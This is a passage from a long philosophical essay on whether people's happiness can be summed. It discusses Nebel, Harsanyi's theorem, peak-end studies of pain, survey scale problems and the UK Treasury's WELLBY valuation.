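Multiplying people's happiness instead of adding it favours the worse off. Suppose new fruit appears in Eden, and one way of sharing it gives Adam 1 unit of happiness and Eve 20, while another gives them 5 each. The unequal division has the larger sum, 21 against 10, but the smaller product, 20 against 25. In another example, they divide $100, each must get at least $1, and Adam's happiness equals his dollars while Eve's equals the square root of hers. Giving Adam $99 produces the largest sum, while giving him two-thirds of the money and Eve one-third produces the largest product.

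Without a common unit, nobody can say whether Adam or Eve is worse off. Skyrms and Narens point out that if Adam's numbers are multiplied by 20, the division that gave him 1 and Eve 20 becomes 20 each, and the "equal" one becomes 100 and 5. Comparing products amounts to comparing proportional changes. Moving from the first division to the second multiplies Adam's happiness by five and divides Eve's by four, and the product rises because five is greater than four. A happiness utilitarian will object that doubling a tiny pleasure then counts for as much as doubling an enormous one. The utilitarian cares about the sizes of different people's pleasures, which this method avoids comparing.

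A calculation can pass the test of meaningfulness without corresponding to anything. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, points out that ranking people by the logarithm of their height gives the same order in inches as in metres, but there is no such thing as the logarithm of someone's height.

Pain causes a more serious problem. If everyone suffers, multiplying their negative numbers gives a positive result for two people and a negative one for three. Skyrms and Narens avoid this by multiplying the sizes of the pains and putting a minus sign in front. But then pains of 1 and 20 come to −20, while pains of 5 and 5 come to −25, so by this method it is better for one person to bear nearly all the suffering. People who favor multiplying because it helps the worse off will object to this.

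The method fails when one person has net pleasure and another net pain. Suppose scenario A gives Eve 2 and Adam −1, and scenario B gives Eve 1 and Adam 0. Subtracting the pain from the pleasure gives 1 for both scenarios. If Adam's unit changes so that his pain in A becomes −10, A's total is −8 and B ranks higher. If his pain becomes −0.1, A's total is 1.9 and A ranks higher. Dividing pleasure by one plus the pain leads to the same reversals. Skyrms and Narens found no sensible and meaningful way to combine the two. The village hall example is such a case, since Carla has a bad evening if the band plays, and a method that fails there is of little use for public decisions.

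The method also cannot determine whether it would be good to create another person. Adding a life worth 2 doubles the product and adding a life worth 0.5 halves it, but the same life can be worth either, depending on the unit.

### Finding a common unit

Edgeworth thought the common unit was the just-noticeable difference, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can detect. He held that all such steps are equal, for all pleasures and all people. He argued that if one step were more pleasant than another, it would contain at least two noticeable steps, and so it wouldn't be the smallest. On this view, if it takes ten steps to get from neutral to Ann's present pleasure and five to get to Ben's, Ann's pleasure is worth as much as that of two people in Ben's state for the same time.

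That reasoning may work when one person feels both steps, but nobody feels both Ann's step and Ben's. Ann may be better at telling similar feelings apart. A wine expert can perhaps distinguish twenty grades of enjoyment where a casual drinker distinguishes five, but this doesn't show that the expert enjoys the best wine four times as much. Edgeworth defended the axiom as practical and "not as proof against metaphysical subtleties".

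Another proposal is to assume that everyone's worst state is equally bad and everyone's best state equally good. One sets each person's worst at 0 and best at 1, and places the rest in between:

(level − worst) / (best − worst)

If Peter's happiness can range from 0 to 10 and Paul's from 0 to 4, then as a share of his range Peter gets 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B, while Paul gets 0.5 and 0.75. B has the higher total, 1.15 to 1. Multiplying Peter's numbers by 100 doesn't change these totals, because his range also grows a hundredfold.

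This gives a definite answer, but there is little reason to believe the assumption behind it. Edgeworth thought that some people have a greater capacity for happiness, meaning that they get more pleasure from the same means, and he concluded that they should get more of the means. His belief that this capacity rises with "evolution" is hard to take seriously today, but people may still differ in it. The assumption is even less plausible if the sum includes animals, as Bentham wanted, since it would make a mouse's best moment as good as a person's.

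It is also unclear whether best and worst states exist. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, doubts that there is a worst possible life, because for any life, however bad, there could be one with much more suffering. One could use the best and worst of the available options, but then irrelevant options would affect the result. With only A and B available, Peter's scores are 1 and 0 and Paul's are 0 and 1, which is a tie. If we add an option C, with a happiness level of 0 for Peter and 2 for Paul, nobody prefers it to A or B. But it widens Peter's range, so B now scores 0.8 for him and wins by 1.8 to 1. Nebel objects on similar grounds to moving the zero to the lowest available level.

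Economists who rank outcomes by people's well-being usually treat each person's level as a plain number, such as 5. Nebel proposes treating it as a quantity with a dimension, like 5 metres or 5 kilograms. He writes it as "5 utils", and invents a smaller unit, the "shmutil", which is a tenth of a util. Multiplying a plain number by ten could mean that a person's life has become ten times as good, or that someone has switched to a unit a tenth of the size. Quantities distinguish these cases, because 50 shmutils are the same amount of well-being as 5 utils, while 50 utils are ten times as much.

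Nebel argues against the view that a ranking of outcomes must stay the same whenever everyone's number is multiplied by the same factor. This view would rule out several theories that many philosophers take seriously. According to critical-level utilitarianism, for example, adding a person makes the world better only if that person's life is above a certain positive level. Suppose the level is 5. A world with Ann at 10 is then better than one with Ann at 10 and Bob at 1. If the numbers increase tenfold, Ann is at 100 and Bob is at 10, so adding Bob makes the world better. Critics conclude that the theory depends on an arbitrary unit. Nebel answers that Bob's life really is ten times better in the second case. If the same lives had instead been measured in "shmutils", each worth a tenth of a util, the critical level would have changed from 5 utils to 50 shmutils, and the ranking would have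 stayed the same.

He compares this to trees that start at 1 metre and double in height every year. If Ann grows one tree for one year and another for two, while Bob grows two trees for a year and nine months each, Bob's are taller on average, at about 3.4 metres against 3. If all these times are twelve times longer, Ann's trees are taller on average, but nobody concludes from this reversal that the year must be the one true unit of time.

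This removes part of the puzzle about Peter and Paul. If 500 describes the same pleasure that 5 did, it means 500 smaller units, which we convert back to 5 of the original ones before adding Paul's 2. The sum is still 7. If Peter really feels a hundred times as much pleasure, the sum should change. But the conversion assumes that Peter's 5 and Paul's 2 were already in the same unit. Nebel, like the economists he criticises, assumes that different people's levels are comparable. Skyrms and Narens's scales don't make them comparable, because each is based on one person's comparisons among his or her own episodes.

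Some evidence suggests that people's feelings can be compared. Kahneman and colleagues note that the relation between a stimulus and the reported feeling, such as the sweetness of a solution and the pleasure of drinking it, has a similar shape for different people. They also think the neutral point is distinctive enough to help match feelings across people. They describe a study in which an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute during a colonoscopy. The average of the observer's highest and final estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings.

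This makes it hard to believe that one person's agony looks just like another's mild discomfort, but it doesn't establish a unit. If one patient felt everything twice as strongly as the others but winced and gave ratings exactly as they did, the results would be the same. A twofold difference may seem far-fetched, but a difference of a fifth is at least as plausible, and it is enough to change the outcome of many close choices. Survey scales have the same problem.

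Comparisons across a single life are also uncertain. Kahneman and colleagues assume that a person's scale stays constant over time, but say this is likely to fail when comparing someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult. Someone who thinks comparisons between people are meaningless therefore has to explain why a man can sensibly compare his happiness now with his happiness at age two. Similar bodies and brains are a reason to trust both kinds of comparison, and that trust should weaken as the differences grow.

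### What adding would mean

Suppose that comparisons between people do make sense. Nebel argues that this is still not enough for a sum, since people can compare the beauty of two statues without there being any such thing as their combined beauty. To add something, one needs a natural way of joining the things that have it, like laying rods end to end. The joining has to meet five conditions, which he states for rods:

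1. If one rod is at least as long as a second, and the second as long as a third, the first is at least as long as the third.
2. Any two rods are comparable in length.
3. It makes no difference which rods one joins first.
4. If one rod is longer than another, it stays longer when the same third rod joins each of them (independence).
5. However small the difference between two rods, enough copies of it will make up for any other difference (the Archimedean condition).

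These conditions hold if and only if we can assign numbers to rods so that longer rods get higher numbers and the number for two joined rods is the sum of their numbers. To measure well-being this way, we need to find something that corresponds to laying rods end to end. Nebel considers several candidates.

**Joining parts of lives.** The sum of two people's well-being would be the value of a single life made of two stretches, the first as good as one person's whole life and the second as good as the other's. This extends Skyrms and Narens's method. The independence condition implies that the order of the stretches doesn't matter, though many people think a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse. It also implies that years of hard work towards becoming an astronaut are worth no more if they lead to success than if they don't. The Archimedean condition implies that enough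 barely good stretches would make a life better than any wonderful life.

One proposal for adding happiness across people is to combine two groups by imagining a world that contains both. This requires some quantity that grows when the groups combine. If that quantity is how good the world is, then the value of a population must be the sum of the value of its lives, which egalitarians deny. If it is the amount of well-being the groups contain, the proposal assumes what it was meant to explain. Well-being might be like density in this respect, since adding more feathers to a pile doesn't make it denser than an anvil. If the quantity is how good things are for the people in the groups, the conditions for adding fail, because when everyone in one group is better off than everyone in another, things are better for the first group however many people the second one has.

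**Living lives in sequence.** In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested comparing populations by asking which one a person would prefer if they had to live all its lives one after another. Nebel gives the example of living Britney Spears's life and then Napoleon's. It is doubtful whether a person could survive such a change. Someone may also be glad of a good life without wanting to live it repeatedly.

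**Combining facts.** Some facts are good for a person in the most basic way, such as the fact that she is happy now. One could add up several people's well-being by replacing these facts about them with equally good ones that could all be true of one person and don't affect one another's value. This avoids the earlier problems because facts about the shape of a life can be included. But it requires that such replacements exist for any number of people, and Nebel sees no good reason to be confident that they do.

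Nebel says he doesn't know whether there is a sum of well-being, and that philosophers should stop assuming there is one. Adding well-being by joining parts of lives is harder to accept for people who think that more than experience matters. A happiness utilitarian who adds up a person's pleasures over time has already accepted that the order of equally pleasant stretches is irrelevant, that an achievement matters only for how it feels, and that enough mild pleasure can outweigh a short ecstasy. Happiness utilitarians therefore have little more to accept, unless they find it troubling to treat many people as if they were one. Nebel's method assumes that a given stretch of life is equally good for whoever lives it. For a hedonist this means that one person's pleasure can equal another's, so the difficulty is again how to compare them.

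### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 appears to reach a sum without any operation of joining. It concerns prospects, which are gambles over possible outcomes, and a fixed group of people. There are three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. One can therefore give person i a number uᵢ for each outcome, and a prospect is better for that person if and only if its average uᵢ, weighted by the chances, is higher.
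2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys the same conditions, and so has a number W of its own.
3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall.

Harsanyi proved that W must then have the form

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where the a's are weights and b is a constant. If a prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody is always better overall, the weights can all be positive.

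The third premise implies that how good a prospect is overall depends only on the list of people's averages. If a fair coin decides between two prospects, each person's average falls halfway between its two values, and by the second premise W does too. With a biased coin, W and the averages all fall the same fraction of the way between their two values. Any function of the averages that always behaves this way is a weighted sum plus a constant, so W must have that form.

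An example from Skyrms and Narens shows how multiplying instead of adding violates the premises. Option A gives Adam 1 and Eve 5, option B gives them 3 each, and option C gives Adam 5 and Eve 1. The products are 5, 9 and 5. A coin toss between A and C gives each of them 3 on average, which is as good for each as B. A planner who multiplies first and then averages gives the coin toss 5 and prefers B, although Adam and Eve are both indifferent between the two, which violates the third premise. A planner who averages first and then multiplies gives the coin toss 9, more than either of its possible outcomes, which violates the second. Adding gives 6 in every case.

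Harsanyi's theorem also still holds if Peter's unit changes. If his numbers are multiplied by a hundred, dividing his weight by a hundred keeps the ranking the same. But the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. A utilitarian needs weights that count equal amounts of happiness equally, and nobody can choose such weights without comparing Peter's happiness with Paul's.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem has little to do with utilitarianism, and John Weymark gave the objection a formal version. The numbers in the sum come from rankings of gambles, and nothing shows that they measure well-being. Suppose each person's uᵢ is the square root of their happiness. This fits the cautious Ben, who prefers a sure evening worth 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0, because the root of 4 is 2 and the average of the roots of 10 and 0 is about 1.6. Now suppose two people have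 4 units of happiness each in one outcome, while in another one person has 9 and the other has none. The second outcome has more total happiness, 9 against 8, but with equal weights Harsanyi's sum favours the first by 4 to 3, which is the prioritarian verdict.

The objection, as Weymark (2005) explains in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is only ordinal. Averaging the uᵢ is one way to represent a person's ranking of gambles, but any formula that puts the gambles in the same order represents it equally well. John Broome and Mathias Risse replied by appealing to measurement theory. Broome argues that a person's good is an arithmetical quantity and that the total of people's utilities measures the total of their good. Weymark grants that Broome and Risse identified a feature of the theory that he and Sen had overlooked,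 but he doesn't think it makes the case for utilitarianism.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi differently. She denies that "well-being" already has a precise quantitative meaning that the utilities could fail to match. If people have no settled idea of what makes one gain in well-being twice another, the gambles can legitimately define it. This is a good reply for theories that are vague about amounts of well-being, but it is less useful to a happiness utilitarian like Tännsjö, who thinks the amount of happiness in an experience is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of gambles.

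Happiness utilitarians can answer more directly by measuring each person's happiness by trading intensity against time, as Kahneman and colleagues do, and assuming Bentham's rule that a prospect is better for a person if and only if it offers more happiness on average. The uᵢ are then amounts of happiness, and Harsanyi's sum is a weighted sum of happiness. The dispute is then about Bentham's rule. If Ben's caution is reasonable, and a sure evening is better for him than a gamble that offers more happiness on average, then the rule is false and Harsanyi's sum again includes square roots of happiness.

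McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) relax Harsanyi's assumptions in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* and prove similar theorems, one of which covers populations of different sizes. They replace the separate numbers for each person with a single ranking that includes comparisons between people as well as within one life, and this determines the overall ranking. The theorems assume that such comparisons are possible, so anyone who doubts that Peter's happiness is comparable with Paul's will not accept them.

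## What measurements of happiness show

Anyone who wants to add Peter's happiness to Paul's has to start from what they report. Whether such reports behave like measurements of a quantity is partly an empirical question. Psychologists have studied it most closely for pain, because they can cause mild pain in a laboratory and ask people about it while it lasts.

### Felt pain and remembered pain

The formula for total happiness adds up feelings moment by moment, but people who look back on an experience don't seem to judge it that way. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 people short films without plots, some pleasant (penguins at play) and some horrible (an amputation). Each film had a short version and one three times as long. The viewers rated their feelings continuously while watching, then rated the film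 as a whole. An average of the strongest rating and the last one predicted the overall rating well, and taking the film's length into account didn't improve the prediction. Psychologists call the reliance on the strongest and last moments the "peak-end rule", and they call the disregard of length "duration neglect".

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier study in which people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. These readers judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The longer series adds five minutes of discomfort and has a higher sum, 19 against 15, but the average of its worst and last ratings is 6, compared with 8 for the shorter one.

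Kahneman and colleagues tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. They asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, each student did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which most still found painful. The students showed their discomfort on a meter from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average reading was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. During the extra 30 seconds it fell by 2.65 points. If it fell steadily, and if the meter's numbers can be taken at face value, the long trial contained about 210 more "point-seconds" of discomfort (30 seconds at an average of 7).

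The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32, 22 chose the longer one. Seventeen students correctly remembered that it had lasted longer, and six thought it had been shorter, but their choices correlated only weakly with their impressions of length (0.16) and strongly with their impressions of overall discomfort (0.80). Among the 21 students whose discomfort had dropped by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with five of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the meter, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

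People's judgments of an episode don't behave like sums, which one could take as evidence against adding up pain over time. Kahneman and colleagues instead call the choice of the longer trial a mistake. They don't believe that the students would have kept a hand in the water after 60 seconds if someone had offered them a towel. The longer trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, so it was worse on any view that counts each moment of pain as bad, including views on which pains can only be ranked. The experiment leaves open whether pain comes in amounts, but it shows that memory would be a poor guide to the total if there is one.

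This complicates building a scale from trade-offs. Ann was supposed to judge that an hour in a warm bath is exactly as good as 15 minutes of a concert and 45 of boredom. If she judges from memory, she may be comparing the best and last moments of each episode, and the resulting numbers would measure how she remembers pleasure, not how much she felt. She can't judge during the experience either, because she can't be in both episodes at once. Moment-by-moment reports avoid the problem, but someone else then has to decide how to combine them.

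Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients rated their pain during the procedure and judged the total afterwards. Their judgments followed the pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but patients didn't remember the long ones as especially painful.

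Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. These patients rated the pain of the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 for the others, and remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9. Over the next five years or so, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. Chance could easily explain that difference, which became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and what it found.

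A happiness utilitarian would approve of prolonging an uncomfortable medical procedure to improve patients' memory of it if this prevented enough suffering later, for example because they returned for a test that caught a cancer early. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, objects that patients would care about being kept in discomfort for no immediate medical benefit, and that telling them the reason might undo the effect on their memory.

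In the 2003 trial, remembered discomfort correlated 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.56 with the average pain and only 0.10 with the length of the procedure. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from studies of this kind. They found that the peak and end together predict people's later judgments well (a correlation of 0.58), but no better than the average of all the moments. Length had essentially no effect. There is thus stronger evidence that people neglect duration than that the peak and end have a special role. People seem to remember roughly how bad an experience was on average, without multiplying by its length to get a total.

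### Whether everyone's 7 means the same

Most data on happiness come from surveys that ask something like "How satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares ways of improving wellbeing, recommends this question in *The measurement of wellbeing* (2019), mainly because it takes about 30 seconds to answer, while rating one's feelings throughout the previous day takes about 40 minutes. The institute accepts that life satisfaction is only a stand-in for happiness. When people answer the same question again within two weeks, their two answers have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7, so a single person's score is a rough guide, although these errors tend to cancel out in large groups.

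Adding or averaging the scores requires more than consistent answers:

1. Feelings come in amounts.
2. Equal steps on the scale stand for equal steps in feeling, so that going from 3 to 4 is as large a change as going from 7 to 8.
3. A person's 7 means the same this year as it did last year.
4. One person's 7 means the same as another's.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that the ranking of two groups by average happiness can reverse if the steps on the answer scale are not equal. Suppose that everyone in one town answers 6, while in another town half the people answer 4 and half answer 9. The second town has the higher average, 6.5 against 6. Now suppose that the steps near the bottom are larger than they look, so that answers of 4, 6 and 9 stand for feelings of 2, 6 and 9. Everyone's place in the order is the same, but the second town's average is now 5.5, so the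 first town is happier.

Bond and Lang proved that some rescaling of this kind can always reverse the ranking of two averages, with one exception. If we line up the people of each town from least to most happy, and everyone in one line is at least as happy as the person at the same point in the other, no rescaling can put the first town behind on average. They argued that survey data are unlikely ever to show that this condition holds, because the answers lump people with different feelings into a few categories. In nine areas of happiness research, including work on marriage, they reversed the standard results with rescalings they considered plausible.

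Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald gave an empirical reply in 2022, using surveys that had followed nearly 700,000 people in Britain, Germany and Australia. The lower the rating people gave, the more likely they were to later leave their partner, job or neighbourhood, or go into hospital, and the relation was close to a straight line. If the step from 3 to 4 were several times as large as the step from 7 to 8, one might expect the chance of leaving to fall much more sharply between 3 and 4.

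The straight line between people's answers and their decisions to leave makes wild distortions of the scale less plausible. But it combines two relations, one between the answer and the feeling and one between the feeling and the decision, and both could be curved in ways that cancel out. People might put up with a bad job until they become very unhappy, while the scale exaggerates differences among the worst feelings. Kaiser and Oswald's result also concerns averages over large groups, so it can't show whether any two people use the scale alike.

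*Measuring the intensity of emotions* (2024), by psychologists at the University of Greifswald, offers a more direct test of whether feelings come in amounts. Instead of giving numbers, participants judge which of two differences is larger, for example whether the gap between their pleasure at picture A and at picture B is greater than the gap between B and C. The researchers then find the numbers that best fit these judgments. Many sets of numbers fit a ranking of feelings, but far fewer also fit a ranking of the gaps between them, because stretching one part of the scale enlarges some gaps relative to others. With enough feelings close together, only the zero and the unit remain arbitrary, which makes it an interval scale. The results appeared to meet the conditions for such a scale and were much more precise than ratings.

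The Greifswald studies are the best answer so far to John Hall's doubt about toothache, since Hall denied that it makes sense to compare the differences between pains. The answers people gave fit together so well that it would be surprising if there were no amount behind them. A sceptic can still say that orderly answers don't prove there is one, since people are willing to answer almost any question about their feelings. The method also gives each person a separate scale, so it doesn't help to compare Ann's numbers with Ben's.

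To compare people's happiness ratings, researchers have to know how different people use the scale. The Happier Lives Institute argues that people try to answer vague questions as they expect others will, so that they will be understood, and that this leads them to space their answers evenly. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, summarise the institute's pilot survey, which gives this idea limited support. Only 56% of participants said they used the scale in equal steps. Most took the ends of the scale to be the most extreme states possible, either for any human being or for themselves, while a substantial minority took them to be the best and worst states they had experienced.

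Differences in how people use happiness scales matter a good deal when their answers are added up. If Ann takes 10 to mean the happiest anyone could be, and Ben takes it to mean the happiest day he remembers, Ann may answer 6 and Ben 8 when they feel the same. The economist Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues have tried to correct for this by asking questions that have the same objective answer for everybody, so that different replies reflect different uses of the scale. They found large differences in scale use, which varied with age and other characteristics, and adjusting for them changed some standard results about wellbeing. Such corrections assume that people use scales the same way when they rate neutral things as when they rate their own feelings.

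### Whether the strongest feelings fit on the scale

A scale from 0 to 10 also seems to imply that the strongest feeling is at most ten times as intense as the mildest. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the true ratio is at least 100 to 1, and that extreme experiences are common enough to matter for policy. They call this the heavy-tailed valence hypothesis. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and a distribution has a heavy tail if very large values occur more often than one would expect from the rest of the distribution.

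Gómez-Emilsson and Percy listed five predictions and tested two of them in a pilot survey of 97 adults, who compared the most intense pleasure and pain they could recall with the second most intense. More than half said the strongest was at least twice as intense as the next, whereas a 10 on a ten-point scale is only about 1.1 times a 9. Over 85% described a larger gap than their own scores implied, and 81% gave finer answers than whole numbers when they could. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use most of the scale fairly evenly, perhaps up to about 8, and then squeeze all stronger feelings into the last few points. If so, the Happier Lives Institute's view could hold for ordinary days but not for extreme feelings.

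The pilot gives only weak support for a ratio of 100. If each experience in a person's memory were twice as intense as the next one down, the strongest would be 128 times as intense as the eighth, but the survey asked only about the top two. A wide gap between those two also doesn't directly show how long the whole scale is, because their ratio would stay the same if every feeling became ten times as intense. The gap is evidence that the most intense experiences stand apart from the others, so the authors also used simulations, which fitted the answers better with a heavy tail than without one.

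People may also be unable to judge ratios of feeling at all. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* reviews the long-standing method of asking people how many times stronger one sensation is than another, and calls the claim that it yields a ratio scale "highly questionable". The participants also relied on memories of peaks.

If the hypothesis is true, however, it makes a great difference to the sum. Suppose a hospital can prevent either one hour of the worst pain or 20 hours of the mildest. If the worst pain is 10 times as bad as the mildest, the hour of it counts for 10 and the 20 hours of the mildest count for 20, so the hospital should prevent the mildest pain. If the worst pain is 100 times as bad, the hour counts for 100, and the hospital should prevent that instead.

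### Pricing pain in money

Economists usually trust what people give up more than what they say. Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, therefore developed a measure that expresses the severity of acute pain as an amount of money. They tested it in three preregistered studies with 330 healthy participants. Each participant received only one kind of stimulus, which was mildly painful, very painful, or very painful but preceded by a painkilling or placebo cream. Neither participants nor experimenters knew which cream was used. In all three studies, the money measure distinguished the more painful condition from the less painful one much better than the usual rating scales did.

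Since nobody experienced both conditions, participants couldn't simply rate one pain higher than the other. The result suggests that part of the trouble with ratings comes from how people choose numbers, and that using a familiar unit such as money reduces that problem. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks different people's pains can be compared.

Garagnani and colleagues' claim that pricing pain in money makes it comparable across individuals is true only if we correct for what money is worth to each person. If Ann wants £20 to go through a pain again and Ben wants £10, Ann's pain may be worse, or she may be richer and so care less about each pound. Random assignment evens this out between large groups, so average prices can show which group was in more pain without that correction. The test was also about detecting a difference in pain, not measuring its size. A price of £20 could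 be a reliable sign of more pain than £10 without being a sign of twice as much, just as a thermometer with unevenly spaced marks can still distinguish a hot room from a cold one.

### A common currency in the brain

Some neuroscientists think that the brain puts different goods on one scale. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice about as often as three drops of apple juice, one drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of the chosen juice on this scale, whichever juice it was. Brain scans have since shown that activity in a nearby region of the human brain follows the value people put on snacks, small consumer goods and money. Researchers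 often call this shared scale a "common currency".

The researchers calculated value from choices, so their results show that the brain has a common measure of how strongly an animal will pursue different things, but not that pleasures are commensurable. Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that wanting and liking can occur separately. Rats that have lost almost all of the brain chemical dopamine stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them, yet they still make the facial movements that normally go with enjoying a sweet taste.

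The neurons also adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same drop of juice produces a stronger response when all the available rewards are small. A firing rate, like a score that Peter gives relative to his own best and worst options, is therefore not a fixed unit. Even if a brain signal did follow pleasure itself, researchers could confirm this only by checking it against people's reports, and two people with the same signal might still feel different amounts of pleasure.

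### A calculation in wellbeing-adjusted life years

Governments have begun to add up survey answers about life satisfaction. A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The British Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. Reeves pointed to the 2021 document and announced no new value (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

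Suppose a council is considering a befriending service for 500 lonely people, and a trial has found that such a service raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. The benefit is

500 × 0.2 × 2 = 200 WELLBYs

and at £13,000 each these are worth £2.6 million, or between £2 million and £3.2 million over the whole range. If the service costs £1.5 million in 2019 prices, it is worth having. To compare the benefit with today's costs, officials must first raise the £13,000 in line with inflation.

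The method partly corrects for duration neglect. The lonely people report how satisfied they are, without having to add up two years of feelings, and an official multiplies by the time, so an effect lasting six months counts half as much as an equal effect lasting a year. The formula for total happiness requires this weighting by time, although each answer is a quick judgment about a life and not a record of moments.

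*The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's general manual for judging public spending, gives less weight to the future than modern happiness utilitarianism does. It reduces the value of later benefits by 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, or by 1.5% a year if they concern health or life. At these rates, a benefit 30 years away counts for about 36% of the same benefit today, or 64% if it concerns health or life. One reason the manual gives is that people prefer to receive good things sooner.

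HM Treasury acknowledges two of the assumptions behind the calculation, that the steps on the scale are equal and that a point is worth the same to everybody. Suppose the council must choose between a clinic that moves 100 people from 3 to 4 for a year and a park that moves 120 people from 7 to 8. The park produces 120 WELLBYs, valued at £1.56 million, and the clinic produces 100, valued at £1.3 million, so the calculation favours the park. But if the step from 3 to 4 is one and a quarter times as large as the step from 7 to 8, the clinic's benefit is equivalent to 125 WELLBYs and the clinic is the better choice. The same is true if each point represents a quarter more feeling for the clinic's patients than for the park's visitors. Kaiser and Oswald's straight line is too rough to rule out errors of this size.

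WELLBYs also use life satisfaction as a stand-in for happiness. The Happier Lives Institute notes that life satisfaction rises strongly with education, whereas how people feel during the day does not, so a policy might produce WELLBYs without making anyone's days more pleasant. Life satisfaction also misses brief pleasures. According to the Treasury, it is unlikely to reflect a single trip to the cinema, so the warden of the village hall couldn't use WELLBYs to choose between the concert and the film. The Treasury's guidance suggests measures of momentary feeling for such cases, but gives no standard way to convert them into money.

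The price of £13,000 adds another assumption, but only when someone compares happiness with money. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* bases the lower end of the range on the value the government already put on a year of good health, and the upper end on estimates of what people would pay for more life satisfaction. Other methods can give different answers. When Anglian Water studied sewage flooding inside homes, the WELLBY method put the harm at £145,220 per property, while a survey of what customers would pay to avoid the risk gave £101,500. The Treasury says the gap may arise partly because the WELLBY figure comes from floods customers had experienced, while the survey asked about reducing the risk of a hypothetical one. It sees this as a reason to lower the WELLBY figure.

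Finally, the calculation adds up gains of any size. If a new bus route raises the life satisfaction of 10,000 people by 0.01 points for a year, it produces 100 WELLBYs. So does a treatment that lifts 20 severely depressed people by 5 points for a year. At the Treasury's single value per WELLBY, each is worth £1.3 million. Survey answers can't show whether the two benefits are equally good, because each respondent rates only their own life.

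## Whether enough small pleasures or pains can outweigh a great one

If the bus route gained one more passenger, the Treasury's method would rank it above the treatment for severe depression. Happiness utilitarians accept such trades and hold that enough small pleasures or pains can outweigh any great one. Many philosophers who are willing to add up pains of similar size, as when comparing five headaches with two, think that adding goes wrong when the difference in size is large enough.

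### Mill's higher pleasures

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill answered the complaint that a theory based on pleasure is fit only for pigs. Earlier utilitarians had replied that the pleasures of the mind last longer, cost less and are safer than those of the body. Mill agreed, but thought that some pleasures are also better in quality, whatever their amount. He judged quality by what people prefer when they know two pleasures and can enjoy both. If they would not give up the first for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of", the first is superior in quality. He thought such people clearly prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, and that few would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have.

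Some people who once loved poetry end up preferring drink. Mill says they lost the capacity for the higher pleasure before they settled for the lower one, so they no longer qualify as judges. That may be true of some of them, but without separate evidence that the capacity has gone, nobody's preference could count against Mill's claim that people who know both pleasures prefer the higher. He gives a better reply to people who distrust the judges altogether, which is that only someone who has felt two pains can say which is sharper, so people who care only about quantity rely on the same kind of judge.

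Roger Crisp tested the idea in 1997 with a story that BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces. A soul in heaven may choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77. Or it may choose the life of an oyster, whose only pleasure is mild, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. To get rid of the oyster life, the angel offers to make it as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life is on average 100 times as pleasant at each moment, the two lives contain equal pleasure when the oyster's lasts 7,700 years. If the oyster's lasts any longer, a soul that wants the most pleasure should choose it. According to *Theories of Well-being*, some people accept this, but many say they would choose Haydn however long the oyster lived.

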